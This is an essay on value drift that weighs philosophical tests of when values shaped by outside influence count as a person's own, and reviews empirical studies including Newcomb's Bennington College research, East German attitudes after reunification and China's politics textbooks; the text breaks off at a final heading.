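# Value Drift and Whether Values Shaped by Outside Influence Can Be Relied On

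## What value drift is and why the source of a value matters

Value drift is a change in what a person cares about that does not come from reasons or reflection she accepts, or would accept if she thought it over. Philosophers of autonomy, welfare economists and people worried about keeping their own moral commitments have written about it, often under other names. They want to know how a person can tell drift from a change she has good reason to accept, and whether she should trust a value less because something outside her produced it.

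Suppose that Anna, a schoolteacher, has no particular feeling for her country at thirty, but at forty she loves it and would give up a good deal for its sake. Few would object if she had spent the decade reading its history and arguing with a colleague, and had concluded that she owed something to the people who built the schools and hospitals she took for granted. If the new attachment had appeared after a head injury, along with a shorter temper, her family would want a neurologist to see her. If the state broadcaster had fed her invented stories about foreign enemies for ten years, most people would say that somebody had done this to her. It is harder to judge the ordinary case, in which she moved to a new town, made friends who happened to be patriots, and became one herself over a few years.

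Anna ends up with the same patriotism each time, so the differing verdicts must be about the legitimacy of the change. A change is legitimate if the process that produced it was acceptable, whether or not the new value is a good one to have.

### Values, preferences and drift

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge her options. Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, counts values among a person's most fundamental concerns, ends and policies, and says they can be recognised by their effect on her self-esteem, which rises and falls with how well she thinks she is serving them. A plumber who values good work thinks less of himself after botching a joint, whether or not the customer notices.

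A preference is a ranking of one option over another, and it may rest on values, beliefs, habits or circumstances. The essay *Choosing for changing selves I* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her choice depends on how likely she thinks rain is and on how much she values staying dry and walking unencumbered. A new forecast can reverse her preference without changing her values. Many apparent changes in values are changes in preference of this kind. If Anna had started flying a flag only because she learned that patriots get promoted, her preferences would have changed without any change in her values.

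Value change is any lasting change in what a person values, whatever its cause or merit. Reflective change comes about through reasons, experience or deliberation that the person can examine and endorse. The border between reflective change and drift is blurry, since a person may never have asked herself whether she accepts the way her friends changed her.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Galen Strawson about whether reflective change is even possible. If a person's new values continue her old ones, she is only working out the implications of who she already was. If they break with the old ones, her own agency did not produce them, so she has not changed herself. Callard answers that what a person does now can depend on a value she does not yet have but is trying to acquire. For example, a student who hears little in classical music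 might take a course hoping to learn to hear more.

Other writers define "value drift" differently. The EA Forum's *Value drift*, an entry on the discussion site of effective altruism (a movement trying to work out how to do the most good), applies the term to any change in the values of an individual or a community, including desirable changes. Joey Savoie, in *Empirical data on value drift*, uses it only for people becoming less motivated to do altruistic things. Marisa (2019), in *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*, compares the two uses and considers drift in the narrow sense almost certainly bad, but is much less sure about drift in the broad sense. This difference is partly due to the definitions, since anyone who values altruism will dislike a phenomenon defined as its loss. Whether committed altruists should take steps against that loss is a separate debate.

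### Every value has outside causes

If outside causes discredited a value, they would discredit all values, old and new, and leave us nothing to judge by. The history books and the colleague Anna argued with were outside influences, but her earlier indifference also came from outside, presumably from parents and classmates who never talked about the nation. John Stuart Mill made the point about religion in *On Liberty*, in a passage reprinted in the course reader *Module 6*. He wrote that the causes that make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

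Economists debated a version of this rule in the mid-20th century. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that rich countries overrate the importance of producing more consumer goods, because producers create the wants that their goods satisfy. He wrote that if a person's wants are to be urgent, "they must be original with himself" (quoted in Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith*). In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), Hayek replied that hardly any wants meet this standard. Innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and people learn to want other things by seeing others enjoy them. Nobody wanted novels, for example, until novels existed. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope was not original with him, and public schools deliberately instil such tastes, sometimes employing writers to do it. He argued that if wants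 acquired in these ways do not matter, then literature does not matter either.

As a reply to the general rule, this is hard to resist. But Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if producers could deliberately determine what consumers want. He denied that they can, because each producer competes with all the others and each consumer also learns from neighbours. So even Hayek thought that an outside influence would count against a want if it was strong enough to determine the want and came from a party with a stake in the result. He settled the factual question of how closely real advertising resembles this rather quickly, but the distinction holds whatever the answer. For example, a single interested party has less power to determine Anna's views if her town has six rival newspapers than if she has only a state broadcaster.

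Copp goes further than Hayek and argues that people would probably have no values without outside influence. He imagines a "state of nature" in which people may have language and affection but no shared culture or norms of cooperation. To value friendship, a person needs the concept of friendship, a stable policy of pursuing it, and a sense of self that suffers when she fails her friends. Copp thinks people are unlikely to have any of these if they lack a culture and must spend their days securing food and safety. He offers this as a generalisation with possible exceptions, like "cats have four legs". If he is right, upbringing creates the person who holds the values, so Anna's parents did not overrule a self that existed before they raised her.

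The incompatibilists described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) accept the sweeping conclusion. They hold that a person does not govern herself if events beyond her control causally determine her motives, and that mind control is only a more obvious example of this. Even if they are right, their view doesn't help Anna decide whether the broadcaster differs from the history books. On their view, if outside events determined her response to both, she was not self-governing in either case.

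### Content, process and endorsement

If outside influence alone is not a reason to distrust a value, we need a more specific test. The possible tests fall into three groups, based on the value's content, the process that produced it, and whether the person endorses it.

A content test asks whether the value is a good one. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes a family of theories on which values that are morally flawed, or plainly bad for the person's own fulfilment, are a sign that she lacks autonomy. On rival theories, an autonomous person can hold any values, so long as she accepts them on her own. One advantage of judging by content is that nobody has to reconstruct ten years of someone's life. But it requires a standard of good values, and a person whose values have just changed cannot simply use her own, because Anna would judge patriotism differently at thirty and at forty.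 The content is also identical in all four of Anna's stories, so a test based only on content has to treat the argument and the head injury alike.

Process tests concern how a person acquired a value. Copp gives the example of Mr. Lonely, an unhappy man without religious convictions who is befriended by a cult and comes to share its values. In one version, the members subtly threaten to withdraw their acceptance unless he adjusts, and Copp says this manipulation compromises his autonomy. In another, the pressure is unintended and unnoticed, but Mr. Lonely's critical faculties play no part in the change, so his autonomy is at least reduced. In a third, he recognizes the group's influence, reflects that he values friendship and belonging, and decides to let the group change him. Copp says his autonomy is not compromised in this version, although the cult and the resulting values are the same.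 Anna's experience with her new friends could fit either the second version or the third, so the bare description of her case does not settle whether her autonomy was reduced.

Childhood is a difficult case for anyone who judges values by how they were acquired, because a small child neither understands nor controls what is shaping her. Copp answers that manipulation wrongs an agent by overriding control she already had, and the child has none yet. He compares her to a robot whose builders install its values before switching it on. The builders override nobody's control, and the robot might still govern its life by those values. This seems too lenient toward some parents. Many philosophers share the intuition, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a person whose education took away her ability to question her own attitudes is governed by her "programmers". Copp could reply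 that such a person fails his conditions for autonomy as an adult, since he also says that an autonomous agent can reconsider and change her values. But the problem would then be her present inability to do this, and her upbringing would matter only indirectly.

Endorsement tests consider a person's current attitude toward a value, not how she acquired it. In Harry Frankfurt's version, the best known, a person governs herself when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. An addict who gives in to his craving governs himself if he has no objection to it, but not if he hates it. On a strict version, the origin of the endorsing attitude makes no difference. This is a serious weakness in cases of propaganda, because successful propaganda produces the endorsement along with the value. For example, after ten years of following the broadcaster, Anna is proud of her patriotism.

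John Christman's proposal combines process and endorsement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, a person acts autonomously on a desire only if she would not reject it after reflecting on how she acquired it. This fits Anna's case fairly well. She might well give up the attachment if she learned that the broadcaster made the stories up, but she might not mind learning that she picked it up from her friends. However, she reflects using her current values, including the new one, and a thorough enough indoctrination could teach her to approve of indoctrination. Philosophers who think this can happen tend to add a historical condition, which requires the value to have the right kind of past whatever the person now says about it.

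### Stable, one's own, or correct

A person's value may be reliable in three senses. It may be stable, so that she will still hold it in ten years. It may be her own, an expression of who she is and not something others put there. Or it may be correct, a sound guide to what is worth caring about.

A value can have one of these qualities and lack another. Brain damage can leave a person with a stable value that her family does not regard as part of her. A student argued into pacifism in October and out of it by March held a value that was her own but did not last. Someone can govern herself with full deliberation and still be wrong about what matters. A child whose parents drill honesty into her by threats may end up with a correct value that was instilled in a bad way.

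Which sense matters depends on who is asking. A friend deciding whether to lend Anna money on her promise to repay it needs her values to be stable. A doctor deciding whether to act on her refusal of treatment needs the refusal to be her own. Anna, wondering whether her country deserves what she is giving up for it, wants to know whether she is right. The content test bears on whether her values are correct, and the process and endorsement tests bear mostly on whether they are her own, but none of the three measures whether they are stable.

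### The current-values standard

In much practical reasoning, we skip these questions and take people's values as given. A current-values standard is any rule by which an outcome is good for a person to the extent that it satisfies the values she has now.

In philosophy, the question of whether a value's source matters belongs with the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the simplest version, on which what is good in itself for a person is getting what she wants, and the stronger the desire, the greater the benefit. She benefits if the desired thing happens, even if she does not feel satisfied. Much of the theory's appeal comes from the thought that nobody can benefit a person by giving her things she does not care about and never will.

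Welfare economics, the study of which policies leave people better off, came to a similar view through its attempts to measure welfare. In 1920 A. C. Pigou still held that welfare consists of states of mind, and used desires, expressed in money, as an indirect measure of them. By 1977 John Harsanyi was writing that the ultimate criterion of what is good for an individual can only be "his own wants and his own preferences". If wants only indicate welfare, a want with a suspicious history might be a poor indicator. But if welfare consists in satisfying wants, a want's history gives no reason to doubt that satisfying it makes the person better off.

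The same standard applies to consent. A person who claims authority over some part of her life holds that others may exercise power there only with her permission. This is why a surgeon may, with a patient's agreement, do what would otherwise be an assault. The patient normally decides based on the values she has when the surgeon asks.

The word "now" is a problem for all of these. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought changing desires were the fundamental difficulty for the desire theory. Heathwood illustrates it with a man who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but dreads the idea when the day comes. It seems plausible that he should be allowed to stay on the ground. But if he would then spend years regretting not jumping, his later desires seem to count too, and the theory needs a rule for weighing them.

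A further problem for theories that add up satisfied desires is that someone can create a desire in order to satisfy it. Derek Parfit imagined offering to improve someone's life by injecting her with an addictive drug. She would wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, and he would supply it free for ever. Such a theory implies that she should accept, but Parfit expected that few people would. One common repair is to count only the desires a person wants to have, which excludes a reluctant addict's desire for the drug. Heathwood objects that this leaves out animals and people who live in the moment without examining their desires. The repair also fails if a broadcaster teaches Anna to love military parades and then puts one on every week, because Anna is glad to love them and her desire still counts.

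## Bennington College and how values change over a life

In one version of Anna's story, she moves to a new town and gradually picks up her friends' patriotism. Psychologists have studied something similar since the 1930s, when Theodore Newcomb followed the students of Bennington College, a small new women's college in rural Vermont, as they moved politically to the left of their parents.

### The students of the 1930s

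Newcomb joined the faculty in 1934. According to Converse's *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, he had joined the Socialist Party in the worst years of the Depression, and learned only on arrival that his new students came from the upper class. He helped organise student political groups and a teachers' union at the college, so he was one of the influences he was studying.

Most of the women came from conservative families and knew little about public affairs. Students' reading notes on the later book about the study, posted in *McAdam, Doug. (1989) The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (2008), describe a close-knit community with a uniformly non-conservative faculty, which encouraged students to become independent of their parents. Newcomb invited everyone enrolled between 1935 and 1938 to take part. His main measure was a questionnaire on "political and economic progressivism", which asked about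 New Deal-era issues such as trade unions and unemployment relief.

Students in every entering class became more liberal as they went through the college. The difference between class years was especially large in a straw vote before the 1936 presidential election. The Republican, Alf Landon, won 62% of the freshmen, 43% of the sophomores and 15% of the juniors and seniors. About 30% of the juniors and seniors chose the Socialist or Communist candidate, compared with 9% of the freshmen.

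Vassar, an older women's college, also held a straw vote that October. Vassar's *October 19, 1936* (1936) records that 60% of its students chose Landon and 28% Roosevelt, almost the same split as among the Bennington freshmen. Vassar's faculty preferred Roosevelt, so liberal professors were apparently not enough to turn a student body against Landon.

A comparison between class years can mislead if conservative students drop out before they become seniors. Newcomb considered this explanation and rejected it, and he had also followed individual students over time. Still, about 60% of the women from conservative families stayed Republican, according to the same reading notes, although new students may account for a good part of that figure if it covers all class years.

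The pattern of who changed suggests that the people around a student mattered a lot. Converse reports that the shift was greatest among the students most involved in college affairs and most respected by their peers. Liberal students were more likely to become leaders, and women tended to name more liberal classmates as their closer friends. A student's subject made only a slight difference, which is hard to explain if the change came mainly from lectures on politics or economics. Newcomb came to see the college as a reference group, a group whose norms a person uses to judge herself.

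Some of the women probably conformed in order to be liked. But the students most involved in college life presumably also heard the most political argument, at dinner if not in class, so the same pattern would appear if the arguments had persuaded them.

The questionnaire also mixed values with beliefs about facts. A banker's daughter might arrive thinking that the unemployed were idle, then learn that millions of them had looked for work and found none. Her score could shift a lot without any change in what she cared about. So Newcomb's results are strong evidence that a new environment can change political attitudes, but weaker evidence that it can change values.

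### Fifty years later

Newcomb studied the same women again around 1960, when they were middle-aged. Converse calls the stability of their attitudes impressive, and says it was as clear among the women the college had converted as among those who had arrived liberal. The sociologist Duane Alwin and his colleagues proposed a third round of telephone interviews with about 400 surviving participants, according to the project's entry on Grantome. Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb published the results in 1991. In the 1984 election, about three in four of the women preferred the Democrat, Walter Mondale, to Ronald Reagan, while most college-educated women of their age voted for Reagan.

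Newcomb argued that graduates had chosen company that sustained their new views. Women who stayed liberal tended to have husbands and friends who agreed with them. A graduate who married a liberal lawyer and made friends among his colleagues would have met few people who wanted to change her views back.

On this account, the attitudes lasted partly because the women faced little pressure to change them. The political psychologist David Sears pointed out in a 1990 review that an attitude may persist because the person resists pressure to change it, or because she never comes under any. We cannot tell how many of the Bennington women would have stayed liberal if they had moved back in with their parents.

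Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, had a better comparison group. He traced 330 people whose applications had been accepted, 212 who went and 118 who did not. The two groups had looked similar on their application forms, but those who went were more politically active afterwards, and still were when McAdam surveyed them about two decades later. In the short term, activism was highest among volunteers who kept in touch with other volunteers, much as Newcomb's explanation would predict. The comparison is imperfect, because whatever kept some people from going in 1964 might also have made them less active later.

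### Measuring values over time

To study values more directly, most psychologists now use a theory that Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It distinguishes ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for people outside one's own group, and for nature). In one version of his survey, people rate items such as "authority" as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Because some people rate everything highly, researchers then subtract each person's average rating from her answers to measure how important each value is to her relative to the others.

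Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Conformity is opposite self-direction, for example, because an employee whose boss asks her to do something objectionable cannot satisfy both. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues found in four longitudinal studies that when one value became more important to a person, compatible values tended to rise slightly and conflicting values to fall. Random errors in answering separate questions would not obviously produce this pattern, so at least some of the change was probably real.

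The usual measure of stability is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. Among people going through no particular life changes, Bardi and colleagues put it at around 0.90 over a month and around 0.60 over two years. These correlations measure whether people keep their places relative to one another. If everyone in a town came to value security more by the same amount, the correlation would be 1 even though everyone had changed.

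A correlation of 0.60 also allows individuals' scores to change considerably. If scores follow a bell curve, about 70% of the people who are above the median on achievement today will be above it in two years, compared with 50% if there were no stability at all. So knowing that Anna's value scores come from such a sample doesn't tell us much about whether Anna herself has changed.

Some of the movement is only measurement error. People misread questions or answer in a hurry, and few have a precise opinion about whether tradition deserves a 4 or a 5. If all the change in people's answers over the first month were lasting, and it continued at the same rate, the correlation would fall to about 0.08 after two years. It is actually 0.60, which implies that most of the first month's change does not accumulate.

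Mood may contribute too. Hitlin and Civettini (2017), in *The Situated Durability of Values*, measured people's values before and after a competition with a rigged result. Positive feedback seemed to raise the ratings of all the values, and negative feedback lowered them. Subtracting each person's average rating would remove a uniform shift like this, but without that correction, researchers could mistake a temporary mood for a change in values.

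A person might also give consistent answers only because she has a fixed picture of herself. If so, the people around her should see more change in her values than she does. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* provides some evidence against this, because over three years other people's ratings of a person's values were no less stable than her own.

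### Settled dispositions

When a person's score changes between two measurements, she may have changed for good, or she may have been having an unusual week the second time and will soon return to her earlier score. Researchers need a third measurement to distinguish these cases.

The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey used this idea in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). They took 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times, two years apart. If adults keep updating their views, a person's third answer should be closer to her second than to her first, because the second reflects what she learned after the first. If she has a settled disposition and her answers vary around it, the third should be about equally close to both.

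The results were mixed, but they fitted the idea of settled dispositions better. Most of the change looked like short-term movement or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and in public behaviour and views on high-profile issues. Bennington fits this reasonably well, since its students were young and the New Deal was a very high-profile issue.

A much longer study of political views, by Sears and Carolyn Funk, also found considerable stability. They used four surveys of 1,272 Americans between 1940 and 1977, which followed them from about age 30 to retirement. Measures of party loyalty and ideology correlated at about 0.80 from one survey to the next, and at 0.65 over the full 37 years. If every change between surveys had been real, permanent and independent of earlier changes, the correlation over the full period would have been only about 0.51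 (0.80 cubed). However, the participants were unusually intelligent and the American party system was fairly steady for most of the period, so people in more turbulent countries may change more.

Adults may nevertheless change more than they expect to. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued this in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), based on surveys of more than 19,000 people. They asked some participants how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered, so 30-year-olds, for example, expected less change than 40-year-olds reported. If this is right, a person who makes a binding plan for her old age is probably too confident that she will still care about the same things.

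The weakness of the method is that it did not follow the same people for ten years. The 40-year-olds might have exaggerated how much they had changed, perhaps because people like to think they have grown. For personality, the authors compared remembered change with the change measured in a study that had followed the same people over time, and found that the two were about the same size. But memories of old values may not be as accurate. Predictions can also understate how much change people expect. Someone may be sure that her values will change without knowing in which direction, so her best guess for each value will be close to its present level, and she will seem to expect no change. Kiley and Vaisey's results are another reason for caution, since they suggest that lasting change in adulthood is not very common.

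### Choosing an environment or being changed by it

Police officers value conformity more than most people do. This could be because police work makes people conformist (socialisation) or because conformist people join the police (self-selection). Researchers cannot tell which from a survey of serving officers, so they have to measure people's values when they join and again later.

Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, surveyed recruits to an English police force. In the second week of training, before they had worked alongside operational officers, the recruits already valued conformity and power more than other Britons their age, and self-direction less. Nine months later they had made arrests and spent time in prisons, but their values had not moved further in that direction. But only 39 recruits completed both surveys, so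 the study could easily have missed a small effect.

The same researchers followed 131 psychology students and 65 business students through three years at an English university. From the first month, the psychology students put more weight on benevolence and universalism, and less on power, than the business students did. These gaps did not grow significantly. To rule out the first month as the cause, they also surveyed prospective students 8 to 11 months before their courses began and found the same differences.

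Some results hinted at socialisation. Psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year valued power more than they had in their first. But they might have considered management because they had come to value power, and the study could not show which came first.

A third study, of Polish migrants to Britain, again found that values fitted the new setting early on, but it found more evidence of socialisation. The researchers think this is because migration changes so much at once. A police officer who values independence can pursue it at weekends, but a migrant has a new job, new acquaintances and a new language, and may have fewer chances to live by her old values. The earlier paper on the structure of value change likewise found larger changes in people who had been through more life-changing events.

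Self-selection cannot easily explain the Bennington straw vote, since the freshmen arrived with much the same politics as Vassar's students. The college was also small and isolated, so it replaced more of a student's old surroundings than a police training course would. But the English students had mostly left home too, and their key values hardly changed. The results may differ partly because Newcomb measured attitudes, which Bardi and colleagues expect to change more easily than values. They cite a study in which engineering students became more favourable to harsh punishment during their degrees, while students of social science and art, who had started with similar views, did not. If Bennington was similar, many of its graduates may have voted differently from their parents while ranking Schwartz's ten values much as they always had.

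Self-selection complicates the worry about outside influence. Police recruits apparently hold values like those of the police before they join, rather than acquiring them from the institution. But they do not choose the values they bring with them, and the police may still keep those values in place by surrounding recruits with people who share them. Both influence and selection affected the Bennington women. The college changed their politics, and they then chose husbands and friends who kept their politics from changing back.

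### Change or noise

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, studied moral judgments over a much shorter period. They wanted to know what an AI system meant to follow people's moral preferences should do when those preferences keep shifting. Participants were shown pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including number of dependent children, years of life they stood to gain, past drinking and record of violent crime.

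Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks.

On average, these people reversed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Reversals were rarer when nearly everything favoured one patient, and more common when the considerations were evenly split. People who took more features into account reversed their answers more often, and those who took longer to decide did so modestly more often. Some of the least consistent people may therefore have been taking the most trouble, so it would be wrong to attribute all the reversals to carelessness. But few of the reversals can have been changes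 in values, because a person who picks one patient at the start of a sitting and the other at the end has probably just found the choice difficult.

The researchers also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature in each session. This let them separate people who changed their answers from people who changed their way of deciding:

| Answers to repeated cases | Way of deciding | Participants | Typical pattern |
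|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Simple approach from the start, increasingly based on the most important features |
| Stable | Changing | 49 | More complex at first, then simpler |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features in every session, with little change in their weights |
| Unstable | Changing | 153 | Many features, with weights that shifted considerably between sessions |

The table divides participants at the sample medians, so it does not show that half of all people have unstable moral views. But AI models trained on participants' choices had prediction error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both.

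A current-values standard is hard to apply here because it is unclear which session should count. Suppose a participant considers six features on Monday and only two the following week. She may have been tired the second time and taking a shortcut, in which case her Monday answers are the better guide. Or she may have learned through practice that the other four features do not matter to her, which would make the later answers better. Keswani and colleagues point out that her choices would look the same either way, and conclude that researchers need to ask people why they changed.

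The longer studies also don't show why a person's values changed. Two Bennington students' progressivism scores could have risen by the same amount between 1935 and 1938 for different reasons. One might have read about unemployment and argued with her father all summer, while the other noticed which opinions got people elected to student committees. If by 1960 both had liberal husbands and sincerely held the views they had acquired at college, their scores could be identical in every round of the study, although only the first had changed her mind for good reasons. Asking them why they changed would help, but by then the second might have found good reasons for her views and honestly believe they were why she had changed.

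## East Germany, China's textbooks and values shaped by the state

Unlike Bennington's students, who chose their college or had parents who did, most people don't choose the state that educates them. Between 1945 and 1990, people in eastern Germany lived under communism while western Germany built a market economy. After reunification, economists could ask people from both sides the same questions to see whether four decades under different systems had led them to want different things.

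### Support for the state after reunification

In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used a large annual survey of German households. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for the financial security of families, and of people who were unemployed, ill, old or in need of care. The five answers ran from "only the state" to "only private forces". The researchers counted the two answers at the state end as support for state provision. They classed people by where they had lived before reunification, even if they had moved since.

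In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to support state provision than West Germans with similar incomes, jobs, education and families. By 2002 the gap had shrunk by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question. At that pace it would have closed 20 to 40 years after reunification, but when interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, it had barely narrowed since 2002, except on unemployment.

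Self-interest explains part of the gap. The East was poorer, so its residents gained more from redistribution, and the gap fell by about a quarter once the researchers accounted for the public money flowing to each region. East Germans were also 11 points more likely to think that social conditions determined their possibilities in life, which is a reason to want the state to help people in trouble, but allowing for this belief reduced the gap only slightly. The interviewers didn't ask about every relevant belief, such as whether private insurers can be trusted to pay, so East and West Germans may still have disagreed partly about facts rather than values.

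The gap was much larger among older people, who had lived longer under the two systems. It was 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier, and 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975. Individuals also changed their answers after reunification. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimate that these changes accounted for about two thirds of the narrowing of the gap between 1997 and 2002, and that the rest came from younger people replacing older ones. The American panel surveys found less lasting change among adults, but those adults' whole political system had not been replaced.

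### Differences from before the division

All this assumes that East and West Germans would have had similar views if Germany had not been divided. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln defended the assumption by pointing out that average incomes in the two regions were almost identical before the war. In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) found from county records that the regions already differed in other ways.

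The Allies had drawn the border along the boundaries of old states and provinces. In 1925, blue-collar workers made up about 36% of the labour force in what became West Germany and 47% in what became East Germany. In the December 1924 election, left-wing parties won 25% of the vote in the West and 41% in the East, and the Communists' share was nearly twice as high in the East. Even among counties that touched the later border, those in the East had a higher share of workers.

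About a fifth of the East's population moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. In later surveys, these migrants wanted a smaller role for the state than other West Germans did. Migrants with this view widened the gap in attitudes between East and West both by leaving one population and by joining the other.

Becker and colleagues still think that communism affected political preferences, but that researchers have probably overestimated the effect. The age pattern is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the oldest East Germans in the survey had stayed when they could have left. We would therefore expect them to favour the state more than people who grew up behind the Wall, even if communism had changed nobody's mind. The changes after 1990 are harder to attribute to the pre-war vote or early migration, because both were fixed by then. But those changes are most directly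 evidence of how life in reunified Germany affected East Germans. The evidence still supports the finding that political systems change what people want from the state, but it does not support using the figure of 14.5 to 17 points as a measure of communism's effect.

### China's new politics textbooks

*Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied a narrower influence with a cleaner comparison. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school politics textbooks as part of a reform meant to give students "a correct worldview". The new books included new sections on the rule of law as the basis of the government's authority, "orderly" political participation under the Communist Party's leadership, and the harm unregulated markets can do.

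Provinces switched textbooks in different years, and each switched only for students just starting high school. In a province that switched in 2008, students who had started in 2007 used the old books for all three years, while those who started in 2008 used the new ones. The university entrance exam was split the same way, so the older students had little reason to look at the new material.

In 2013 the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. They compared students from the same province who had used different textbooks, which removes the effect of lasting differences between provinces, such as wealth. Younger students might differ from older ones anyway, so the researchers also compared the same year groups in provinces where both had used the same textbooks. For example, if trust in officials rose by 0.3 points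 from one year group to the next in a province that switched textbooks, and by 0.1 points elsewhere, the estimated effect of the new textbooks would be 0.2 points. A local recession or earthquake could distort this estimate only if it affected students very differently from those one year older. Attitudes also barely moved in the government's direction before the switch, and several jumped with the first year group to use the new textbooks.

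Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and considered China more democratic. They were more sceptical of free markets and of unrestricted democracy, and less likely to have invested in shares or bonds. Attitudes changed modestly, by around 10% to 20% of a standard deviation. The researchers also calculated the persuasion rate, which is the share of people without a given view who would adopt it because of the textbooks. The median across all questions was 8%, compared with an earlier estimate of 3% to 8% for Fox News in the United States.

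The government had less success with its other aims. National identity, attitudes to ethnic minorities and political activity did not change significantly. Support for protecting the environment either stayed the same or fell.

Some students may have been repeating what they had learned for the exam, although no exam had covered how much they trusted the police, and their answers ranged across the whole scale. Trust in banks and foreign investors did not rise, so the new books had not made students more trusting in general. The response rate of 18.6% is a bigger worry. The researchers later persuaded 347 students who had not completed the first survey to fill in a paper version. Most of the results were in the same direction, but the result on unrestricted democracy was quite different, so it is less reliable than the one on trust.

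Much of what changed was students' beliefs about matters of fact, such as whether officials take bribes. The new textbooks also contained some accurate information. Students who had used them were more likely to know that villagers elect their village heads, which is some reason to think China more democratic. On the questions closest to values, about national identity and whether the environment should come before growth, the government did not change students' views. The study is therefore better evidence that a state can change how people see their society than that it can change what they care about.

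### Welfare economics when policies change preferences

Economists have traditionally taken people's tastes as given and asked how well a policy satisfies them. George Stigler and Gary Becker defended a strong version of this practice in a 1977 article, "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", which proposed treating tastes as stable and much the same for everyone, and explaining differences in behaviour by prices, incomes and acquired skills. On their account, a woman listens to more and more classical music because practice has made each hour of listening more rewarding, while her tastes have stayed the same.

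This discipline is useful because an economist who can appeal to a change in taste whenever a prediction fails can explain anything. It fits the part of the German gap that came from public transfers, but it fits the rest less well unless some other difference in costs, skills or information explains it.

Bowles (1998) argued in *Endogenous Preferences* that economic institutions help to form the preferences economists use to judge them, which makes those preferences "endogenous". He traced the assumption that institutions don't shape preferences to Thomas Hobbes, who asked readers to imagine men springing fully grown from the earth like mushrooms. Bowles counted any lasting reason for behaviour, including values, as a preference. Institutions influence these reasons by determining whom people meet, what tasks they do and what they can expect in return. In an example he took from the psychologist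 Leon Festinger, a factory worker becomes a foreman and has to give orders. This clashes with the opinions he held as a worker, so he soon adopts those of the other foremen.

If Bowles is right, economists who assume fixed preferences cannot accurately predict a new policy's effects or coherently evaluate it. Kranton (2017), in *The Devil is in the Details*, compares this to Robert Lucas's criticism that macroeconomists forecast a new policy's effects from the economy's past behaviour, even though the policy changes the economy. For example, a ministry might measure how much people dislike risk to decide whether to replace state pensions with private accounts. But *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* presents a model in which attitudes to risk depend on exposure to market risks. In such an economy, the reform would change the attitudes the ministry had measured.

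An example with two regimes shows the difficulty for evaluation. Suppose that people who grow up under regime A rate A at 8 out of 10 and B at 5, while people who grow up under B rate B at 8 and A at 5. If A is in force, every citizen rates B 3 points lower than A, so an economist who judges by people's current values should advise against switching to B. If B is in force, she should advise against switching to A for the same reason. She therefore approves whichever regime exists, and on this basis cannot advise a country that is choosing between them for its children.

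Looking ahead to citizens' later values doesn't settle which regime is better. Once everyone who remembers the old regime has died, the citizens will rate the new one at 8, just as they would have rated the old one if it had stayed. In a mixed population, the average ratings depend on how many citizens grew up under each regime. If four fifths grew up under B, B averages 7.4 and A averages 5.6. If four fifths grew up under A, the averages swap, although neither regime has become better or worse.

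The standard can still be used to choose between the regimes if people from both prefer the same one. If those who grew up under B rated A at 7 and B at 6, everyone would favour A. Their agreement could still mislead if people had lowered their hopes because they had few options. The problem hardly arises for many policies, since a small change in petrol tax won't change most people's values. It matters most for schools, broadcasting and welfare systems, which can influence people for decades.

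It also gives governments a bad incentive, because they can get a higher rating by raising citizens who are easier to please instead of by governing better. The Chinese textbooks increased students' trust in local officials without replacing any officials or making them more honest. An economist who measured the quality of government by citizens' approval would have recorded an improvement.

### Deliberate and unplanned influence

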